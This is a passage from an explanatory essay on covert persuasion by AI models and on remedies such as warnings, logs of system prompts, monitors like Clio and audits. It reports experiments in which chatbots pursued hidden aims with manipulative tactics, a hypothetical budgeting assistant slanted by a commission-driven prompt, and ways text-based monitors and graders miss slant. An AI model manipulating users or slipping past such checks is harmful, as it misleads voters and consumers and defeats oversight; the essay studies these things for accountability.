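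In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed whether to allow denser housing, a subject close to the one on Ana's ballot, with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions. Across both, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. People's trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

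Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced the change in people's views by 3.2 points, and the warning that also named the side reduced it by 3.5. This difference is small, but the published figures imply a margin of error of about 3 points on it, so naming the side could still help a good deal.

Both experiments used only chatbots that were trying to persuade, so they cannot show whether people who had read the warning would also discount a fair assistant. There is some reason to worry that they would. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT truthfully corrected people's mistakes about economics. The strongest warning that it was biased against their party made the corrections 28% less effective. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief,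 the share who gave it up completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who saw this warning still engaged with ChatGPT, writing more and arguing harder than people who saw no warning.

A warning that halves persuasion is not always good, because people can learn from an assistant that is trying to persuade them. A health agency that uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination might have to show the same notice as a commercial lobby, and could face the same distrust.

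A general warning also does little to help someone challenge an influence. Being told that language models sometimes emphasise one side gives Ana a reason to be careful with every assistant, but no evidence about the one she used, so she has no basis for a complaint to the firm.

### Warnings during the conversation

Someone who reads a warning before a conversation has to remember it when the manipulation happens. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tried warning people during the conversation instead. They put a cartoon dog beside the chat window and used a separate AI model to check every reply for manipulative tactics, such as flattery or a lopsided comparison of two brands. When the model flagged one, the dog barked, and a message named the suspected tactic and asked the user to think again.

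The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a presentation. The researchers had scripted it to use such tactics at ten points. At one point, it described one hotel warmly and a cheaper, better-rated one in a single flat sentence. People without any warning made the choice the chatbot was steering them toward 71.7% of the time, while people who had the dog and could dismiss its messages did so 53.7% of the time. Half of the people without a warning chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with this version of the dog.

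Other versions of the warning seemed to help less. People followed the chatbot in about 60% of the decisions if they had read a briefing about the tactics beforehand, and in 63% if they had to type a reply to the dog before continuing. Neither figure was reliably lower than 71.7%. But each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, and its results can't be used to rank the versions.

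About three in ten of the dog's barks were at replies that the researchers had scripted as innocent. The dog may therefore have made people wary of every suggestion, which would also lead them to refuse more bad ones. The choice of hotel is harder to explain this way, because everyone had to pick one of the two.

Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the manipulative messages. People who had heard the dog bark resisted the chatbot better, but they did not reliably report more manipulation afterwards than anyone else. They may have seen no point in flagging a message that the dog had already caught, in which case the low numbers are weak evidence of what they noticed. Still, a regulator who relied on users' flags would have received no reports of the manipulative messages from most participants.

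### Telling people what data the system uses

A firm could disclose the personal data behind its assistant's answers. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme example in *Sensed but Not Told*. They had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two conversations, the headset sent the person's heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot, which had instructions to guess their state of mind and adjust its tone. The experimenter told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

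Before people knew the chatbot was using their sensing data, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole study, their opinions moved toward the chatbot's side in 53% of the conversations with the data and 26% of those without. The chatbot also had extra instructions only when it had the data, which may account for some of the difference.

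Participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive once they knew about the sensing, but there was no sign that it changed their opinions any less. They all found out at the same point in the session, so tiredness or familiarity could explain the lower ratings. The study had 24 participants, so it could also have missed a real drop in persuasion. If the result holds up, telling people about an influence can lower their opinion of the persuader without reducing how much it persuades them.

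The experimenter told people that the chatbot could read their heart rate, but not which of its replies had changed as a result. Similarly, if Ana read a notice that the assistant uses her address, she would still be unable to tell whether people on other streets had heard more about traffic than she had. Wei and colleagues want systems to let users inspect such adjustments and to offer a mode that really does no sensing.

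### Why did the autocomplete warnings fail?

These results are more encouraging than those of Williams-Ceci and colleagues, whose warnings did not reduce the effect of a biased writing assistant. Several differences between the experiments might explain this.

| Experiment | What people learned | When | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That it was an AI | Before and during | Conversation | No effect larger than about 2 points |
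| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Its aim and instructions | Before and during | Conversation | Attitude change fell by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | That someone may instruct an AI to persuade | Before | Conversation | Attitude change fell by about half |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | That a reply looked manipulative | At that moment | Conversation | People followed 53.7% of steered suggestions, down from 71.7% |
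| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | That the assistant was biased | Before or after | Writing | No significant reduction |

The notices may have differed in how specific they were. Scientific American says the autocomplete warning told people that the AI might expose them to misinformation, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, recalls telling them that the AI would be biased. The researchers modelled their messages on warnings in real AI applications, according to a passage from the study quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*. Such warnings tend to be about mistakes, and someone who expects mistakes will look for false statements, which a slanted suggestion may not contain.

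But the notice doesn't seem to need details of the particular conversation, because Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as the one that named the chatbot's side. Learning that somebody has a motive may be what matters. The experiment with ChatGPT and economic beliefs is consistent with this, since a notice that the model was biased against the reader's party reduced persuasion more than a notice about bias in no particular direction.

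Timing is a weaker explanation. Unlike the autocomplete warnings, a barking dog or a permanent banner reaches people while they read the slanted text. But Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though they also gave it only beforehand.

Whether a warning helps could also depend on the setting. In a conversation, a person who learns of the other side's aim can argue back, and people in several of these experiments did. Someone using autocomplete has no one to argue with, because the slanted words go into their own essay and the argument becomes theirs as they write. A warning about the assistant may not make them careful with their own writing.

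Two of these explanations, motive and setting, fit the results, and none of the experiments can separate them. Researchers could do so by giving Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's statement of intent to people using a biased autocomplete, and the autocomplete warning to people chatting with a persuasive chatbot. If the statement protected the writers, the wording would explain the results. If it didn't, telling people about a slant may be of little use whenever an AI helps them write.

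### What European law requires

The disclosure that European law emphasizes most, telling people they are talking to an AI, had the least effect in these experiments. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, but it lets the companies design the notice. The requirement does not apply where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are interacting with an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% of people knew this without a label, so the exception could cover many ordinary assistants.

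Another part of Article 50 concerns systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Organisations that use one must tell the people exposed to it. A company that adjusted its arguments to users' heart rates would probably have to give them much the same notice as Wei and colleagues' participants received. But the article does not require a company to tell users what its chatbot is trying to achieve, or who is paying for it. (The Act separately bans some manipulative techniques.)

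Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, goes further. Most of it has applied since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor. An advertiser that uses personal data to decide who sees an advertisement must also tell recipients the main criteria and the logic behind the choice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but they think it is a better model for lawmakers than rules about labelling AI content.

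Their experiment only partly supports that proposal. They showed people the chatbot's aim and instructions, which the regulation does not require of advertisers, and they did not test naming a sponsor or explaining the targeting. When Salvi and colleagues put "Sponsored" labels on books, it made little difference to what people chose. If similar rules applied to Ana's assistant, she would learn that a developers' association was behind it. That would give her someone to complain to, which Article 50 does not, but she still would not know what the association had told the assistant to do.

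### Slants that nobody wrote down

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could print the chatbot's instructions on a card because someone had written them, but when a slant comes from training, there are no written instructions to print.

A firm whose assistant has such a slant may have nothing to disclose. It could truthfully tell Ana that it has given its assistant no instructions about housing, and she might well conclude that the answer was balanced. As people learn to rely on firms to disclose the influence they intend, they will be more reassured when a firm discloses none.

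If firms must disclose only what they know, they also have a reason not to test their assistants for slant, because they might have to publish the results. A dishonest firm could publish harmless instructions and use others. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise this and recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit, which would deal with dishonest firms but not with firms that don't know their assistants are slanted.

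Two of the other remedies don't depend on what the firm knows. A general warning covers accidental slants as well as deliberate ones, and the watchdog judges the text of a reply regardless of what caused it. But the watchdog's model reads only one exchange at a time. A slant like the one Ana met may lie in what the assistant left out, and the model could detect that only if it had a baseline to compare the reply with.

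### When people approve of the result

Suppose the firm emails Ana a month after the vote and admits that its assistant favoured the measure. She now supports the apartment buildings, so she may well reply that the assistant was right. Similarly, most people who had kept their book in the bookshop experiment stuck with it after the debriefing. The firm also has no false statement to correct.

Ana's approval might be sound. People often come to agree, for good reasons, with a view put to them by someone who has an interest in it. But the email gives her only her new opinion to judge the answer by. She learns from it that she heard one side, but not what the other side would have been. The firm could send the missing arguments along with the admission. If Ana read them and still supported the measure, her approval would mean more. Telling people which books the chatbot had promoted, as Salvi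 and colleagues did, is not the same as helping them find a book they would have liked better.

Even well-founded approval doesn't answer the complaint. A patient can be glad of an operation and still object that the surgeon never asked for consent. Pettit's objection to the firm's power over Ana's choices would still apply if she were pleased with the result. She could approve of how she voted and still want a rule against secret instructions about ballot measures.

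The firm could also tell people other than her, such as the man who voted no and blamed bad luck when his side lost by 400 votes. He never used the assistant, so he has no new opinion to defend and would not be tempted to excuse what the firm did. A private email to users would not reach him, but if the firm had to publish the admission, he would have a reason to object.

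## What could records of instructions and conversations prove?

The company behind Ana's assistant could write such an admission only if it still knew what it had told the assistant to do, and when. A log records the instructions and questions a system received, the answers it gave and the version of the system that gave them. A useful log would have the following parts, only some of which users can normally see.

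| Part of the log | What the user can see today | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and the replies | Usually everything, and services such as ChatGPT and Claude offer a download | What the assistant said and left out |
| Model version | Often a product name, seldom the exact version | Whether an update changed the answers |
| System prompt in force | Rarely, though some companies publish their own | What the company wanted |
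| Personal data and memory | Often a list of saved facts, seldom which ones shaped an answer | Whether the assistant adapted its answers to the user |
| Experiments that included the user | Almost never | What happened to similar people who got something else |

Users can therefore already get the most private part of the log, while the company holds most of the evidence that would reveal a purpose. Sometimes two companies each hold part of that evidence. In Ana's case, the news site has the system prompt, but the developer that supplies the model may be the only one who knows exactly which version answered her.

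### A suspicious pension choice

Suppose Declan, a 64-year-old in Ireland, can either buy an annuity, which pays a fixed income for life, or keep his pension savings invested and draw on them as he needs. Between January and June he discusses the choice 40 times with the assistant in his budgeting app. He wants the annuity at first, but in June he puts the money in a fund. He later learns that the app's owner earns a commission on the fund.

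His transcripts include his January message saying that he wanted the annuity, so he doesn't have to rely on his memory, which may have shifted toward his new opinion. He can also check whether the assistant told him anything false and whether it ever mentioned the fund's charges or the commission. He counts 29 answers that favoured investing and 11 that did not.

But he cannot tell whether anyone wanted the assistant to lean that way, or whether 29 is too many for a man in his position. If he kept asking about leaving money to his daughters, even a fair adviser would have talked more about investing, because a basic annuity stops paying when its owner dies.

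Now suppose Declan obtains the system prompts and finds that on 1 March the app's owner added a line asking the assistant to stress the flexibility of keeping a pension invested. The line is evidence of a purpose, and its date lets him compare the answers from before and after. Before 1 March, 5 of 10 answers (50%) favoured investing, and afterwards 24 of 30 (80%) did. If he had found no such line, a slant could still have come from training.

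The line may not have caused the whole rise. Declan's questions could have changed in March, or a new version of the model could have arrived that week. To find out, someone would have to ask the same version of the model the 30 later questions, with and without the line. They would have to ask each question many times, because a chatbot can produce 1,000 different responses to the same prompt, as the legal-affairs site Lawfare points out.

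If the answers favour investing 80% of the time with the line and 65% without it, about 19 or 20 of the 30 answers would have favoured investing anyway. The line accounts for only four or five of the 24 that did, and nobody could say which ones. Like Kalla's experiment, this comparison would miss any slant the model already had from training. It also requires the developer to keep old versions of the model usable.

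Even a perfect replay can't show what Declan would have done with his money without the new line, but records of experiments might offer some evidence. Companies often try out a change on a random share of their users. Suppose the app's owner gave the new line to 10,000 people and withheld it from another 10,000. If 1,500 people in the first group bought the fund, compared with 1,200 in the second, the line led to about 300 extra purchases. If it put nobody off, about one in five of the 1,500 buyers would not have bought without it.

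If Declan was in the first group, he would have strong evidence that the company profited from a hidden instruction, but there would be only a 20% chance that the instruction changed his own decision. A court that required him to show that it probably did would rule against him.

### Reading millions of conversations at once

Declan can read 40 conversations himself. A company cannot read millions, and its users would not want it to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic has language models do the reading instead:

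1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic.
2. The system converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. The system sorts the groups into broader categories.
5. Staff explore the results on a screen that works like a map.

The models that write the summaries and descriptions have instructions to leave out private details. Clio also discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any group whose description still contains private information. When Tamkin and colleagues checked a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private data in the final groups. Clio also categorized 19,476 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations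 cost about $49.

These protections have limits. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from summaries like Clio's. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for people breaking its rules, it turns off the minimum group size and the final check so that a few authorised staff can trace a result to an account.

Before the American elections of 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about politics to catch users who were misusing Claude, for instance to write campaign material. Researchers can use the same tools to examine what Claude says to users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply depended more on judgement than on fact. They then had a version of Claude name the values each reply expressed, either openly or through the advice it gave. For example, urging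 an unhappy employee to reshape their own job expresses a belief in personal agency.

Claude's replies expressed 3,307 different values, most often helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Some values depended on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" appeared unusually often in relationship advice. Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, mostly when someone wanted harmful or explicit material. It tended to state its own values openly when it was resisting or redirecting the user. Users are least likely to notice Claude's values in ordinary helpful exchanges, where they stayed implicit.

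A list of values does not measure slant, however. The answer Ana received would probably be labelled clear and thorough, but neither label shows which side it favoured.

Another problem is that Claude classified its own conversations, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inclined to judge its own behaviour as helpful. Human reviewers found that the values it extracted fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time, but this is weaker evidence that it missed little. If the assistant and the classifier both treat an answer with four arguments for one side and one for the other as balanced, the classifier will approve every such answer, however large the sample. Another company's model would be a better judge only if it did not share this slant.

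Clio might also miss the patterns in Ana's town. Its published results leave out business customers, such as the news site. It doesn't support analysis by geography, so it could not show that some neighbourhoods heard more about traffic than others. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it misses rare patterns and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. If a company answered a complaint by saying its bulk analysis had found nothing, the complainant would have good reason to keep asking.

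### What companies say their models should do

Pettit's objector needs a basis for objecting, and some AI companies have published one. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies want their models to behave.

Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on Claude's behaviour and says publishing it lets people tell which behaviours are intended. The January 2026 version asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It treats any influence Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Businesses that build products on Claude can customise it but may not turn it against its users' basic interests.

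OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default and to avoid steering users with an agenda. The 2025 Model Spec counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering, which fits the answer Ana received fairly well. But the rule is about the assistant's own agenda, and businesses and users can override most of the guidelines, so it is unclear how far the rule protects Ana from an agenda that a business wrote into the system prompt.

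System prompts give more direct evidence of intent. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for Claude's own apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt caused a scandal. Anyone can search these for a line about a ballot measure. But the published prompts don't include those that business customers write, and both Ana's and Declan's assistants got their instructions from such a customer. An outsider also has to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

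A company could make its prompt history harder to falsify without publishing the prompts. It would run each new prompt through a standard mathematical function that turns any text into a short code, and publish the code that day. Changing a single comma produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to a long prompt. If a regulator later demanded the prompt, the company would have to hand over a text that produced the same code. This would stop the company from passing off a rewritten prompt as the original, but not from secretly using a prompt whose code it had never published.

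If a company has published a rule requiring its assistant to be balanced, Ana can say that the company broke its own rule, without having to argue that assistants ought to be balanced. The rule also makes it easier for her to see the slant as grounds for complaint. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a public reference point that people can use to criticise its approach.

But a published rule does not entitle anyone to a remedy. The company can reply that its model sometimes fails to behave as intended, and cite the rule as evidence that the slant was an accident. Vague rules are also hard to enforce. Declan could show much more easily that the assistant broke a rule to disclose commissions than a rule to care about his interests. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because judgement works better in new situations, and accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour harder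 to predict and evaluate.

EU consumer law similarly treats a company's failure to honour a code of conduct as misleading only if the commitment is firm and verifiable. It is also doubtful whether a company's rulebook for its own model counts as such a code.

### Who has a right to see the records?

In the EU, Declan could begin by requesting his personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to a copy, normally within a month. The copy should include his messages, the facts the assistant stored about him and probably its replies. It may also include the record of any experiment the app put him in.

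Declan can ask for his data even if he only wants it as evidence. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free copy of their dental records, even though the patient wanted the records for a claim against the dentist. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse this right for purposes other than data protection. The system prompt is harder to get because it is the same for every user, so it is probably not data about him.

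The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to record events automatically, and companies must keep these logs for at least six months. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments have postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The European Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026), and they are now in force (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

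Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the stand-alone category covers fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it for advice. Declan's probably isn't either, since the entries on private finance concern systems that assess people's credit or price their life and health insurance.

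Ana's assistant might be on the Act's list, which includes systems intended to influence how people vote in a referendum. The company would probably have to keep logs if the developers' association had the assistant favour the measure on purpose, but it would not if the same slant came from training. The duty to keep records therefore depends on an intention that someone may need the records to prove. Even if the company keeps logs, regulators can demand them, but the Act gives Ana no general right to see them.

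The United States has approached the problem through federal purchasing. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results.

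The order therefore treats openness as a remedy for ideological instructions, which is close to the idea that people must be able to see persuasion to contest it. But the only ideology it names as an example is diversity, equity and inclusion. A government that can inspect prompts could also press vendors to adopt its own slant.

Agencies have applied the order unevenly. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires them to ask vendors for basic documents and a way for users to send feedback, but lets each agency decide whether to ask about system prompts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

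The Energy Department asks for more in a contract clause from its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Contractors must describe, on request, any system prompt that materially affects the model's behaviour. They must also let the government log and audit its conversations, and give notice before making changes likely to affect neutrality.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, moved the other way. Its June 2026 draft still held contractors to both principles, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause took effect on 19 October without most of that wording or the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the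 model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The government can also test for bias itself. A formal rulemaking will follow, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued its own guidance that month in support of the two principles.

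These rules do little for Ana or Declan. They cover only what agencies buy, and the order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. But if contractors accept the Energy Department's clause, other companies will find it harder to argue that describing a system prompt to an outsider is impractical.

### An archive of everything people ask

The most serious objection to keeping logs is that they record people's illnesses, debts and family quarrels. They would also help a manipulator, because anyone who had read Declan's 40 conversations would have a good idea of which arguments work on him.

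A company that keeps such an archive may lose control of it. In May 2025, an American court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The order lasted about four months. Crowell reported in November 2026 that a judge in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, had appointed a privacy ombudsman because the company's privacy policy was ambiguous.

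But this objection applies to only part of the log. System prompts, model versions and the overall results of experiments need not contain personal data, and a company needs only one copy of each, however many users it has. It could keep them for decades without storing users' questions. In Declan's case, they would supply the purpose, the date and most of what a replay requires.

The company could leave users with the only copy of their conversations. It would delete the text and keep just its code, computed in the same way as the code for a prompt. If Declan complained, he would hand over his copy, and a matching code would prove that he hadn't edited it. This protects privacy well, but people who don't notice they are being persuaded have little reason to save their conversations. Researchers would also have to get thousands of people to share their copies before they could look for a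 pattern.

Companies could instead keep conversations for a short time. This limits what a thief or a court can obtain, and it keeps enough to investigate a sudden change that somebody spots within days. But a 30-day limit would have been too short for Declan, because it would have erased his January message and every conversation from before the new line appeared. People may take years to discover that they made a bad pension choice.

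A third possibility is sealed access, where the company keeps the records encrypted and a court or regulator must approve opening them. EU law already has something similar for trade secrets. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming secrecy over an automated credit assessment must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person assessed may see. Sealed access would work well for system prompts, but it is riskier for conversations because a future government could change the rules on who may open them.

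Finding a pattern doesn't require everyone's conversations. If 10,000 voters in Ana's town asked about the housing measure, a random sample of 1,000 answers would show what share favoured it, to within about three percentage points. A small sealed sample, together with permanent records of prompts and versions, would reveal most of what a complete archive could about the company's conduct, at much less risk to its users. But Ana kept no copy of her conversation, and there is a nine in ten chance that the sample would not include it. She and others in her position might learn that the assistant had favoured the measure but never be able to recover what it told them.

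## How could an audit find an influence that no single user can see?

Ana could not have learned much about whether her assistant was slanted, even from a complete copy of her conversation. Suppose that replies vary by chance, and that a fair assistant would favour the housing measure in 50% of its answers while hers favours it in 60%. The answer she got, which favoured the measure, is then only 1.2 times as likely to come from the slanted assistant as from the fair one. If she had thought the two equally probable beforehand, she should now think there is about a 55% chance that hers is slanted.

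In an audit, someone other than the affected user systematically tests a system's behaviour or effects. An auditor who collected 1,000 answers would expect about 500 favourable ones from a fair assistant, give or take 30, and about 600 from Ana's. Auditors can get such evidence from the assistant's answers, its effect on people, or real use.

### Reversing the question

The simplest test of the answers is to send an assistant pairs of requests that differ only in the side, group or value they mention. (Civil-rights groups test landlords in the same way, with matched pairs of applicants.) Suppose an auditor asks Ana's assistant for 100 leaflets supporting the housing measure and 100 opposing it, in pairs with matching wording. The results might look like this:

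| | Leaflets for the measure | Leaflets against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant agreed to write | 100 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Average number of arguments | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Leaflets that concede a point to the other side | 11 | 38 |

Nobody who read only one leaflet would find it odd. To rule out chance, the auditor could count which leaflet in each pair is more thorough. Suppose 62 pairs are about equal, the supporting leaflet is more thorough in 30, and the opposing one in 8. If the assistant had no preference, the 38 uneven pairs should split roughly in half, and a split as lopsided as 30 to 8 would occur only about once in 2,000 audits.

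Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of this kind, with 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, evaluations of evidence and jokes. A Claude model graded whether the answers to both requests were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on equal treatment, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The models acknowledged opposing views much less often. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of answers, while Llama 4 did so in 31%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok to 9% for Llama 4.

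The comparison between companies is rough because Claude ran with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make a substantial difference.

The choice of grader also mattered somewhat. GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A hurried human reader could easily miss this kind of slant too.

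Ana's assistant might pass this test. She didn't ask for either side's leaflet, and an assistant that argues equally well for both sides on request can still give one side four-fifths of the space when someone asks an open question. An overall score of 66% also does not show which side got the worse answers.

OpenAI's test comes closer to Ana's case because it includes neutral questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, looking for five faults:

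- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially those with strongly liberal wording. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

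Outsiders have reported more slant than OpenAI did. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested leading models for the Washington Post with questions from Westwood and colleagues' research. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, and only right-leaning arguments in just one. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the Post tested a later model and looked at which side's arguments appeared, while OpenAI graded how serious each fault was. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have expected quite different answers from ChatGPT.

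Both companies also train their models to meet the standards they test for. They should, but this makes a good score weaker evidence of how a model will answer questions outside the test. Anthropic has published its prompts, so others can check its results, but any developer can also train models on those prompts. An outside auditor should therefore keep some questions secret.

### Testing the effect on people

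An audit that only checks text for slant may overestimate or miss the text's effect on readers. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen argues that automated tests of a model's replies can't measure their effect on a reader, which depends on who the reader is, what they already think and how long they have been talking to the AI. Gausen prefers randomised trials.

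Such trials can also pick up effects that users' satisfaction would hide. Gausen's team had about 3,500 people use versions of an AI that differed in how much they acted to build a relationship with the user. Over a month, people sought the AI's company more but enjoyed it less.

Google DeepMind used a trial to separate trying to manipulate people from succeeding. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of roughly equal size:

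- One group talked to a model with a hidden aim of promoting one option and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to a model with the same hidden aim but no instructions about tactics. It was not allowed to deceive people or make things up.
- The last group used no AI and read a set of cards.

People gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers then offered them a chance to act on that opinion, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

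To measure attempts at manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and attacks on outsiders. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal.

On public policy, both models changed more opinions than the cards did, with no reliable difference between the two models, although an auditor who counted tactics would call the first more than three times as manipulative. Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those where the model attacked outsiders or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when people resisted.

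An audit that only reads text can miss this kind of influence. A model whose system prompt names a goal in bland terms can be about as persuasive as one told to manipulate, but an auditor would flag far fewer of its replies.

The cards were one-sided too, so the trial has no neutral comparison group and shows how much more the AI moved people than slanted cards did. In the health studies, the model without instructions about tactics strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. That may only be because the cards, which participants took for focus-group reviews, were unusually convincing. The trial also counts every change of opinion in the intended direction as a success, including those people made for good reasons.

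The AI's effect varied widely by topic, from strongest on investments to weakest on health, and people in India differed from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A British audit of investment advice would therefore be weak evidence of how the same model affects Indian voters.

### How many people does a trial need?

Small effects require very large trials. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

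n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if there is one. The numerator is 15.68, and halving d quadruples the number of people needed.

| Effect (SD) | People per group | With attitudes measured beforehand (r = 0.8) |
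|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 121 | 44 |
| 0.10 | about 1,570 | about 560 |
| 0.034 | about 13,600 | about 4,900 |

The first row shows the effect Kalla found for one openly persuasive conversation, and the last row shows the effect for eight weeks of covert argument. The right-hand column shows how much it helps to ask people's opinions before the trial. Most of the variation in what people think afterwards was there at the start, so researchers can subtract it. If earlier and later answers correlate at r, researchers need only 1 − r² times as many people, which is 0.36 times as many when r is 0.8.

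The formula assumes that the groups are equal in size, that answers vary equally in both, that people don't influence one another and that nobody drops out. Real trials don't meet all of these assumptions. If a fifth of participants leave, the auditor has to recruit about 6,100 per group to keep 4,900. Answers given a year apart might correlate at only 0.6, which raises the number needed per group to about 8,700 even if everyone stays.

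By the same formula, a trial the size of Kalla's has a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.07 if the analysis adjusts for earlier attitudes.

These figures also assume that the auditor knows which opinion to measure. To find a slant nobody has noticed, the auditor might test 20 opinions, and one would probably look affected by chance alone. A threshold strict enough to prevent this raises the sample needed in each group from 4,900 to about 9,300.

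An outside team could afford the smaller of these trials, since two groups of 4,900 people would cost about $200,000 at $20 a person. A company with 100 million users could easily run it by giving a random few thousand of them a different version and adding an opinion question. But if the company did this without asking, it would be influencing people's opinions without their noticing, which is what the audit is meant to detect. Participants would have to consent to a study of opinions in general and learn the details afterwards.

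### Auditing real accounts

Most tests of an assistant's answers use a fresh account, but a user's own assistant may remember their job, family and past questions. A company can check real use by running a grader over stored conversations, with privacy protections like Clio's. When OpenAI did this with a sample of ChatGPT's traffic, it estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses showed signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1 in 100 were political, up to 1% of those could show bias and the estimate would still be correct.

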